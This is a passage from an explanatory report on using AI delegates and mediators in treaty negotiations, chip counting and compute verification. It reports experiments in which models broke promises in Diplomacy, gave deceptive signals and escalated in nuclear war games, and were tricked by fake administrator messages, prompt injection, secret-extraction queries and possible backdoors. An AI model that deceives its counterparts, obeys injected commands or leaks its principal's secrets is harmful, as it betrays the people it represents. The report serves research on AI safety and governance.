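Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found the same weakness when they had models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers make alliances. They staged a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey tried to win them over. Reasoned argument and appeals to fairness had little success. Lies worked 11% of the time, and fake commands from an administrator 31%. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, with no instructions on resisting such attempts, so a stronger or better-prepared delegate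 might resist them much better.

Principals could enforce some limits with ordinary software instead of relying on the language model. In TradeWar, such software checks TACTIC's proposals before signing and blocks terms that the rules don't allow. A company might similarly have software reject any pause over ninety days, even if its delegate had been persuaded to accept one. The delegate might not need to know the limit, in which case it couldn't reveal it. This works for numerical limits, but it would be much harder to write software that detects when a clause giving inspectors "reasonable access" concedes too much.

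None of these experiments measured how often delegates exceeded an explicit mandate when nobody was trying to trick them. This is a serious gap because the safety of using a delegate depends on it staying within its mandate. A delegate might also deliberately mislead its own principal, which is a separate problem.

### Keeping a promise

TradeWar cannot test whether AI systems keep their word, because signed terms take effect automatically and no country can break them. The game Diplomacy is a better test because players negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time, and no rule holds them to their promises. Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, after training on human games and with special planning software. Duffy and colleagues built a system that lets ordinary language models play without such training.

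Researchers tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in each round of messages, and another checked them against the model's next orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from Google, broke about 35% of its promises on average, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke about 51%. The models kept some kinds of promises much more often than others.

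| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% broken | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The models kept promises of restraint more often than promises of action. But as Duffy and colleagues point out, the models seem to promise neutrality where it is easy to keep. A player with no plans in the Balkans, for example, loses nothing by staying out of them. The result may therefore not carry over to a pause in AI development, which is also a promise of restraint, because a developer that pauses gives up something it badly wants to do.

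The percentages probably overstate betrayal. The study counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as illegal. The models handled support orders especially badly, which may explain some of the last column. The judging was also rough. Three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time on 50 messages. The study had no human players for comparison, and people also lie to one another in Diplomacy.

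In a real treaty, the state decides whether to keep the main promise, such as a cap on its training runs, and its delegate may have no say. The delegate's honesty would matter most during the talks, when it gives assurances about what the state wants or will accept. Experiments have not yet separated a delegate's honesty in the talks from a party's reliability in keeping the agreement.

### When one side has the better model

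Rivals are unlikely to have equally good AI delegates. The side that is ahead in an AI race may well have the better one, because the system it is building could also bargain for it. If better models get better deals at the expense of weaker ones, the side that is behind has a good reason to keep AI delegates out of the negotiations.

Duffy and colleagues had each model play the board game Diplomacy 20 times as France, against six copies of the same small model. Their score combines survival, territory and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Mistral-Small averaged 31.1. Territory on the board is finite, so the stronger model's gains came at the expense of the other players.

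It is less clear that o3 won by negotiating. When the researchers banned messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points. With messages allowed, the lead shrank to 0.65 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that o3 held back from attacking players it was on good terms with. The two models never faced each other in this test, and 20 games leave a lot of room for chance. Still, the result fits a later analysis of Cicero, cited by Duffy and colleagues, which credited Cicero's success mainly to strategy and much less to communication. A stronger model's advantage may lie more in working out what to ask for than in persuading others to agree.

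The other experiments provide little evidence about unequal models. Participants in the MIT competition supplied only prompts, although Inject+Voss shows that clever instructions alone can exploit an opponent. In TradeWar, all the language-model agents used the same underlying model. Kong and colleagues did swap the countries between the two sides in their main games, so that an agent couldn't win just by having the richer country. *PieArena*, a benchmark that adapts cases from business-school courses and also pairs models with people, corrects statistically for the same problem. An experiment on treaties would need a similar control, since a strong state with a poor delegate could still get better terms than a weak state with a good one.

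Differences in power may also change which tactics work. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. In the earlier example, B would be in that position once A had pulled far ahead, and A's delegate would have little need to be pleasant.

None of these results comes from agents that bargained for real people with their own money or security at stake. Companies that use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers must know something about how agents perform when real money is at stake, but supplier contracts are routine and the buyer can usually find another supplier.

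### Models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put models under much greater simulated pressure by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. According to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), the models played 21 games with 329 turns in all and could choose anything from diplomatic protest or surrender to full nuclear war. In an earlier experiment described by Futurism, all five models tested were willing to recommend nuclear weapons.

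No model in Payne's games ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and when both sides found each other's signals credible, the conflict sped up. The models also tried deception by signalling intentions they didn't mean to follow.

Accounts differ on whether the models in the games only threatened nuclear strikes or carried them out. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Both are probably describing the same games, since 20 out of 21 is 95%.

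These are bad qualities in a delegate. If B's delegate never gives ground, B ends up in a race even when a deal would leave it better off. The finding about threats also suggests that if two rival governments used such delegates to coerce each other, their threats might lead to escalation instead of concessions.

The simulation may have encouraged the models to escalate. According to *AI goes nuclear* (2026), a senior researcher at RAND, an American research institute, asked whether its design rewarded escalation. The study had not yet been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Duffy and colleagues' experiments give some support to the RAND researcher's concern, because rewriting the prompt changed how models played. Under the gentlest of their three revised prompts, Mistral-Small left its units where they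 were in 46% of its orders. When the prompt described holding still as certain defeat, the figure fell to 24%.

Together with the MIT results, this suggests that language models don't have one fixed negotiating style. Similar systems were accommodating over a rental contract and unyielding over nuclear weapons. Whoever writes a delegate's mandate and describes the situation to it may determine much of what it does. If two rivals were negotiating over AI, it would matter whether their delegates understood the talks as a contract negotiation or as a crisis they had to win.

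### From games to treaties

Very little public research tests AI systems on the work of foreign ministries. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and its governance from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 relevant papers. Seven of them use strategy games, mainly Diplomacy. Judging by their titles, the other five concern military decision support, war games, escalation, territorial disputes and ethical choices in international events, and none appears to test two delegates negotiating a treaty.

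The search was probably incomplete. It relied mostly on titles and abstracts, and Payne's study, which came out in February, is not among the five. Governments may also have run secret tests. Pozniak and Sania excluded work on general bargaining, such as the MIT competition, because it is not set in international institutions, but including it would not fill the gap.

An AI system's skill at foreign policy is hard to test for several reasons. The game Diplomacy has a fixed board and fixed legal moves, while real negotiators can invent new kinds of terms or dissolve the institution that enforces the old ones. Governments hide their preferences, so outsiders can't be sure what a good result would have been. Governments also want several things at once, including security, economic advantage and survival at home, and they disagree internally about which matters most. A researcher who gives a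 treaty a single score therefore has to favor some of these priorities over others.

Vague wording is the most immediate difficulty for an agreement on AI. In TradeWar, the software rejects a deal unless it states the parties, the product, the direction of trade, and the type, size and duration of the term. No such standard format exists for a "training run" or a "major military operation", so two delegates could agree on either phrase and record a success, and their governments might discover only in a crisis that they had read it differently.

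A treaty on AI would also give its negotiators few chances to learn. TACTIC's score on the Economic Health Index rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 games as it adjusted to the results of earlier deals. A version without memory between games reached only 65.2, but the two did equally well in the first three games. Rivals negotiating a pause would be doing so for the first time, so their AI delegates would not yet have the advantage that memory provides. The rivals would also care more about a delegate's worst possible mistake than its average performance, and a few hundred sales of a chair provide little evidence of how bad that mistake could be.

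Some of these abilities should carry over better than others. Careful preparation helps in almost any negotiation, and an AI adviser can list each side's interests or compare two drafts without any power to commit its principal. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing bounded tasks like these, such as finding ambiguous clauses in a draft, and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. Tests of whole deals are weaker evidence, because they reward agreement or points and a treaty may need neither. There is almost no evidence about keeping promises over years, since the Diplomacy study checked each promise only against the next set of orders.

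The models in these experiments are also older than the ones a government could use now. Newer models may well plan better and resist simple tricks like a fake system message, but they aren't necessarily more honest. Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how often it broke its promises, although four models are too few to settle the matter.

A foreign ministry could test an AI delegate on a past arms control negotiation where historians know what each side would really have accepted. But a language model was probably trained on those histories, so it might reach the right terms by recalling them.

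## Neutral AI mediators and the problem of secrets

In the earlier example, B kept only 26 of the prize once A's delegate knew B's limit. A mediator could make better use of the same secret. Each side would tell the mediator things it would never tell its rival, and the mediator would reveal only whether a deal exists and on what terms.

Human mediators offer something similar, but nobody can selectively erase a person's memory after talks fail, as Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Engineers can, at least in principle, erase an AI system's record of a session.

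### What a proposal gives away

Suppose A tells the mediator that it needs at least 45% of the prize, and B says it would concede up to 75%. The mediator proposes the midpoint, 60%. If A knows that the mediator always splits the difference, it can work out B's limit from the proposal and its own limit. A learns this too late to change the deal, but rivals that sign one agreement will probably negotiate another. The mediator could reveal less by choosing at random among a few fixed terms that both sides would accept.

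A failed session also reveals information. If A asks for 65 and hears that no deal exists, it learns that B would concede less than 65. If A could return with 60, and then with 55, it would soon find B's limit. The two sides would therefore have to fix the number of sessions in advance.

Sometimes the secret is simply that something is possible. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manhattan Project. News that the Americans had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. A mediator that proposed a ban on one obscure training method might likewise reveal to B that A had made the method work.

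### How a session would run

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed using an AI model as a trusted go-between in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. Their simplest example involves two people who want to know which of them is richer without saying how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs it will take (two whole numbers) and the only answers it may give ("first" or "second"). For two developers bargaining over a pause, the steps might be these:

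1. The developers agree on the model, the exact prompt, the form of each side's input and the permitted outputs, such as "no deal" or a number of days.
2. Engineers from both companies inspect the model and its software and try them on invented cases.
3. They load everything into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, and both companies check this against the version they inspected.
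4. Each company sends in its confidential position in encrypted form.
5. The model compares the positions, and a separate program releases the result to both sides if it is one of the permitted outputs.
6. The system deletes the rest.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of a session, both sides must be able to verify that information leaves only by the agreed route, and the model must be competent and trustworthy enough for the task. In early 2025 they thought engineers could meet each condition only in part. Cryptographers can prove that some methods of joint calculation leak nothing, but nobody can prove this about a language model that reads free text.

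Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model could do exact work by asking Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small Google model, to check solutions to a puzzle about colouring networks. It was right only 35% of the time. Newer models would probably do much better, but even this one was more likely to write correct code for checking a solution than to judge one correctly itself. This suggests that a mediator's language model could read the two sides' documents while ordinary code compares the numbers.

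### Two delegates in a sealed room

Stephenson and colleagues put two delegates, one for an inventor and one for an investor, inside the same kind of hardware instead of a single mediator. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the investor has seen it, they can copy it without paying. Inside the hardware, the inventor's delegate can show the investor's delegate everything. If the delegates agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the session.

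Suppose an invention is worth 80 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without the sealed room, the inventor shows nothing and keeps 40. With it, the delegates split the extra 40 evenly, so the investor pays the inventor 60 and gains 20. Two AI developers might trade an unpublished safety technique this way.

This result depends on secure hardware and on delegates that act in their principals' interests. Stephenson and colleagues relax both assumptions. They find that when delegates make moderate errors, both sides are still better off if the buyer caps its delegate's budget and the seller's delegate rejects low offers. They also treat the hardware as safe only for secrets below a certain value. That limit depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to be caught and what the penalty would be. If the secret is worth more than that, the inventor should reveal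 only part of the idea.

The value threshold is a serious problem in an AI race because it makes the sealed room least reliable for the most valuable secrets. A penalty that deters a cloud company from stealing a start-up's idea is unlikely to deter a government from stealing the training method behind the world's most capable model.

### How well the seal holds

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version of Shumailov and colleagues' proposal. They ran three small open models on secure Intel and Nvidia hardware and tried to extract secrets from them with specially crafted questions. Without further protection, the models leaked secrets in 49 to 100% of these attacks. The hardware stopped outsiders from reading the computer's memory, but it could not stop a model from putting a secret in its answer.

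Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite any that still leaked. Leaks fell to about 5% or less. Checking an answer took under nine seconds and rewriting one took about half a minute, delays that hardly matter in a treaty negotiation. The remaining risk may be larger than these results suggest, because the model used to find paraphrased secrets during scoring was the same type as the one used to block them, and both may have missed the same leaks. Duddu and He also assumed that everyone trusts the chip makers, and they left out side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

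A secure room also helps little if the delegates inside don't act as though it is secure. Bottazzi and Park tested ten models as the seller's delegate in the inventor's problem, over 2,000 runs. A buyer asked about an invention, and another model scored how much the delegate revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the delegate knew about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
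| A statement that they were not secure | 0.303 |
| A statement that they were secure | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and a check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a check that failed | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported statement, which anyone could type, had much more effect than adding a passed check to it. The effect of a passed check varied widely between models. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its disclosure from 0.569 to 0.163. All ten models revealed less when the check failed.

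The test used no real secure hardware, and each delegate wrote only one reply, so it was not a full negotiation. But Bottazzi and Park had seen a similar problem earlier, when they let language models negotiate confidentially in the board game Diplomacy. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more. The simplest remedy may be for principals to check the hardware themselves and tell their delegates exactly what to disclose.

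### The limit on a mediator that only listens

Even if the hardware is perfect, each side can lie to the mediator. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that the possibility of lying limits what any mediator can achieve. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller, but the thing being sold could be a pause in AI development.

Suppose B wants A to hold back a new model for three months and is willing to pay. The delay costs A an amount c and is worth v to B. Each knows only its own figure, and the other side considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. They should agree whenever v is greater than c. That is true half the time, and the gain in those cases averages 1/3, so perfect bargaining would produce an expected gain of 1/6.

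A mediator could get honest figures with the following rule. Whenever v is greater than c, B pays the cost that A reported and A receives the value that B reported. Neither side can get a better price by lying. But if v is 0.8 and c is 0.4, B pays 0.4 and A receives 0.8, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.4. The subsidy averages 1/6 over all cases, which is as much as the whole gain from bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no method that secures every worthwhile deal needs a smaller subsidy.

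Their general result applies whenever the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and every figure in each range could occur. In those cases, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile deal while also making honesty each side's best policy, letting each side refuse when it expects to lose, and using no outside money.

In the example, without a subsidy, v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average across the deals that go through. If the two sides agreed whenever v was greater than c, the average gap would be only 1/3, so some worthwhile deals have to fail. The best mechanism excludes the least valuable ones by closing a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

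One way to reach this result is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the average if B's price is higher. A then has a reason to ask for more than c, and B has a reason to offer less than v. In equilibrium A asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have gained them 0.2 together.

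To find the total loss, let d be the amount by which v exceeds c. Its probability density is 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This is about 84% of the possible 1/6, so about 16% of the value is lost. The share of deals lost is larger, because the two sides agree in only 9/32 of all cases when they should agree in half, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail.

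This limit would apply even to a superhuman AI if it had only the two sides' claims to go on. Whatever bargaining game the sides might play, a mediator could collect their figures in confidence, work out how they would have played, and announce the same result. A limit on mediators that take confidential reports therefore applies to every form of bargaining.

Other distributions of costs and values can give worse results. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best unsubsidised mechanism always keeps at least half of the possible gain, but in some cases barely more.

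The theorem fits an AI race only roughly. It assumes that nobody could learn anything about B's value from A's secret, but a secret breakthrough by A would also reduce what B could expect to gain from racing. The example also has a single issue and a price in money. International agreements cover several connected issues, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, and a government might find it politically impossible to pay its main rival to slow down.

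There are ways around the limit. If B's value were certain to be above 0.6 and A's cost certain to be below 0.5, a price of 0.55 would always suit both, and neither would need to reveal anything. A fear of catastrophe that both sides openly share could make such a price possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a 1991 result by McAfee that full efficiency is sometimes possible when the expected gains are large and an outsider with no private information can absorb any surplus or shortfall. Other countries that fear an AI accident might be willing to do this.

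### A mediator that can check

Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that nobody can check what either side reports. If A had to give the mediator its accounts and training records, the mediator could estimate c itself. With reliable figures for both sides, it could set a price halfway between them and close every worthwhile deal without a subsidy.

Checking one side would be enough. If the mediator knows that c is 0.4, it can offer B the delay for 0.4, and B will accept exactly when the deal is worthwhile. But B would then take the whole gain, so A would gain nothing by opening its books. Stephenson and colleagues' sealed room also depends on checking one side, since only the inventor has a secret and the investor's delegate can examine the invention.

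In the earlier race, secret breakthroughs left the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning too far apart for a deal. A mediator that examined both breakthroughs might conclude that the true figure was 0.6, which would restore the bargaining range of 45 to 75. It could propose 60 without telling either side how close its rival was, since that knowledge could make the race more dangerous if the talks failed. But each side would have to accept the estimate without seeing the evidence, and a general who is sure of winning may conclude that the mediator is wrong.

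A mediator could check some secrets by counting chips, reading training logs and running tests on an unreleased model, but it would have no comparable way to check how much a president fears an accident or how badly a company's board wants to be first. A party could also upload its second-best model and hide its best one. Checking compliance after an agreement is signed involves much the same difficulty.

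### AI mediation between people

The best-known experiment on AI mediation, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, involved no secrets of this kind. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions, and a system called the "Habermas Machine" drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts, put forward the most widely acceptable one and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

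*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion. The model asked people what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, which turned slogans into considerations that others could recognise. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

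These experiments suggest that language models can find wording that people who disagree will accept. That would be useful for the preamble of a treaty, and perhaps for some of its clauses. But unlike the participants, a government has reasons to exaggerate its negotiating position to a mediator, and it will have to carry out any concessions it makes.

The United Nations has used AI in peace mediation for a more modest purpose. Around 2020, its teams held large online dialogues with people in Yemen and Libya and used software to help group the answers and see where opinion lay. This helps a human mediator understand the public without asking the warring parties to trust a machine with their secret limits.

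### Whether both sides could accept the mediator as neutral

A mediator could favour one side without anyone noticing. In the race with a range from 45 to 75, a biased mediator might propose 65 when a fair one would propose 60. B would still prefer 65 to racing, so it would probably accept. The system would then delete the confidential positions, which would have shown that B could have had a better deal.

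The bias could come from whoever trained the model. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model and ruled out backdoors, which are hidden instructions that change its behaviour when a particular word or pattern appears. That is a strong assumption when a rival's company trained it. Engineers could run thousands of invented cases twice, swapping the two sides' names, and see whether the terms change. This should reveal an ordinary bias towards one country, but it could easily miss a backdoor triggered only by a phrase that isn't in the tests.

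Inspection also makes it easier to cheat. As Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, both sides can fully verify the program in the sealed environment only if the model and its software are open to them. But a side with its own copy could try a million versions of its opening statement and submit the one that moves the proposal furthest in its favour, or one that tricks the model into revealing the rival's limit. In the MIT competition, Inject+Voss got its opponents' limits even without a private copy.

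Duddu and He allowed for some rehearsal, since their attackers knew the defences and used the model's responses to improve their questions. This makes the low leak rates encouraging. But a government could use far more computing power to rehearse, and the side ahead in the race would probably have more of it. The two sides could make rehearsal harder by allowing only short, structured inputs, or by approving several models and picking one at random just before the session.

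Two American developers might accept a model from a third company, because they already buy chips from the same suppliers and could sue over a breach of contract. The United States and China lack that common ground. The secure hardware that Duddu and He used comes from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, and its users must trust any attestation with the manufacturer's signature. Chinese officials would have to rely on the honesty of American companies to protect their negotiating secrets, and American officials would surely refuse to rely on a Chinese equivalent.

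Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker by letting the two sides run a model jointly on encrypted data that neither can read. Duddu and He rule this out as far too slow, citing about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a small model. At that speed, a 700-token proposal would take about two and a half days, which might be acceptable for a treaty, since diplomats often wait longer for a reply. But the best current models are much larger and write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the real delay could be months or years.

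Alternatively, each country could supply a mediator. Both systems would receive the same confidential positions, and a deal would go forward only if their proposals were close. Neither side could then bias the result through its own model alone. But secrets would be harder to protect, because each would be held in two systems, one of them built by the rival.

The two governments could first try a mediator on secrets that neither would greatly mind losing, perhaps through the incident channel they agreed on in September. Each government would submit a private list of AI incidents, and the system would report only the types that appear on both lists. Duddu and He tested a model on this kind of task, asking it to name the categories that several private lists had in common. With the defences in place, its answers scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Errors of that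 size in a list of incidents would waste some officials' time, but similar errors about the two sides' limits on training could lead a mediator to announce that no deal exists when one does.

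## Verifying that the other side complies

Verification is any process by which rivals who have signed an agreement find out whether the other side is keeping it. Each side can use unilateral methods, such as satellites and spies, without the other's help, but cooperative methods require the other side to let inspectors in or accept monitoring devices. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect AI agreements to rely heavily on cooperative methods, because outsiders can't see what a computer is calculating.

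A pause in AI development would require checks on computing hardware and the training runs that use it. It would also require checks on research, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If an AI mediates or enforces the agreement, both sides would have to verify the AI too. Hardware is the easiest to check, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Research leaves fewer traces, and nobody yet knows how to verify how an advanced AI system will behave in a new situation.

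### How much detection is enough

Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose A would gain 20 by secretly breaking a pause, but B has a probability q of catching A, in which case A loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 60. A expects to lose by cheating when the expected penalty, 60q, is larger than the expected gain, 20(1 − q), which is true when q is above 25%. In general, q has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

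Several weak methods can reach this level together. Two methods that each catch 15% of breaches would catch 28% between them. A monthly inspection with a 10% chance of finding a breach would have a 27% chance of finding it within three months. Both figures assume that the checks fail independently. If A keeps its secret chips in a building that inspectors never visit, more inspections won't improve the chance of finding them.

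Late detection deters less. If A has already trained its new system when B finds out, A may keep the gain and accept the penalty, in which case q has to exceed 33%. Higher stakes also make deterrence harder. With a gain of 300 and the same penalty, q would have to exceed 83% even if A lost the gain when caught. Somebody also has to impose the penalty. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) leave open what response would deter a breach.

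### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Under these pessimistic assumptions, they judged what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

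| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
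| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause in training belongs in the fifth row, so on this view the two governments could not verify one today. Any detailed rule about human control of weapons, which Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen might lead to, would be even harder to verify. These are expert judgements rather than test results, and Harack and colleagues add that nothing will happen without political will. Five years is also a long time in a race, since A's chance of winning in the earlier example rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in one year.

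### Finding and counting the chips

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

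The plan also bans clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the two limits are reasonably consistent.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, would start verification by giving each country 120 days to list its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. The draft describes its numbers as guesses. Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the total with sales and production records.

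New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies are involved in making them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

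Inspection is the most ready method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras could watch the chips between visits. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a remote location check that times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The paper suggests trying such methods on export controls first, as practice for a wider agreement.

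Undeclared sites are the main weakness in verification. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Some people have suggested that states could put data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this would work at the scale that frontier training needs.

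A site with a thousand H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 days with the chips running at half their rated speed. Breaking that limit might not gain the site much, because two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set theirs at 10<sup>27</sup>, which the same site would need 64 years to reach.

Engineers, electricians and suppliers who know about a secret data centre might reveal it even if satellites miss it, though a smaller site employs fewer people who could do so. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible within a year. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up such methods quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

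### Checking what the chips are doing

Most agreements would let companies keep running their existing models, so inspectors at a declared data centre would have to distinguish this work from training a new model. A recent experiment suggests they could do so from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitoring program learned from these recordings what idling and answering users looked like, without any examples of training, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 bouts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

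Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson reports that two of them, also from 2026, were 97% and 98% accurate, but one kind of disguise cut detection to as low as 43%. Kimpson's own test didn't include that disguise, so it is unclear whether the new method would do better against it.

The new method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work, and an owner could secretly train a model while inspectors are making the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed every trace of the best-hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording sessions and occasionally run disguised training of their own to check whether the monitor still detects it.

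The test used one chip running one small model, so its results may not hold for a data centre. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the real rate, but even a rate a hundred times lower would keep a large team of inspectors busy. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something its owner hadn't declared, which may be a harmless mistake.

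To settle such cases, inspectors would need to look at the computation itself without carrying off its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data and software behind each computation. The code reveals nothing about them, but the owner can't later substitute other data without the code failing to match.
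2. The other side chooses which computations to examine.
3. The owner sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The code proves that it is the same data.
4. Software there tests whether the computation broke the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Random checks would make this practical. If 300 randomly chosen slices of computing time all pass, the other side can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the total breaks the rules. But 1% of a site with 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, enough to break MIRI's limit within a month. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks.

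Some of today's chips can already produce the codes, using the same kind of sealed environment that a mediator would need. Otherwise, separate devices could record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines a version of this that covers all data passing between a cluster and the outside world. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside the chips would take several years, because factories would have to produce enough new chips to matter. Each side would also worry about what else the other had put in the chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Unless both sides replace their chips, external devices look like the better choice, but nobody has yet shown that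 they work at scale.

### Checking research

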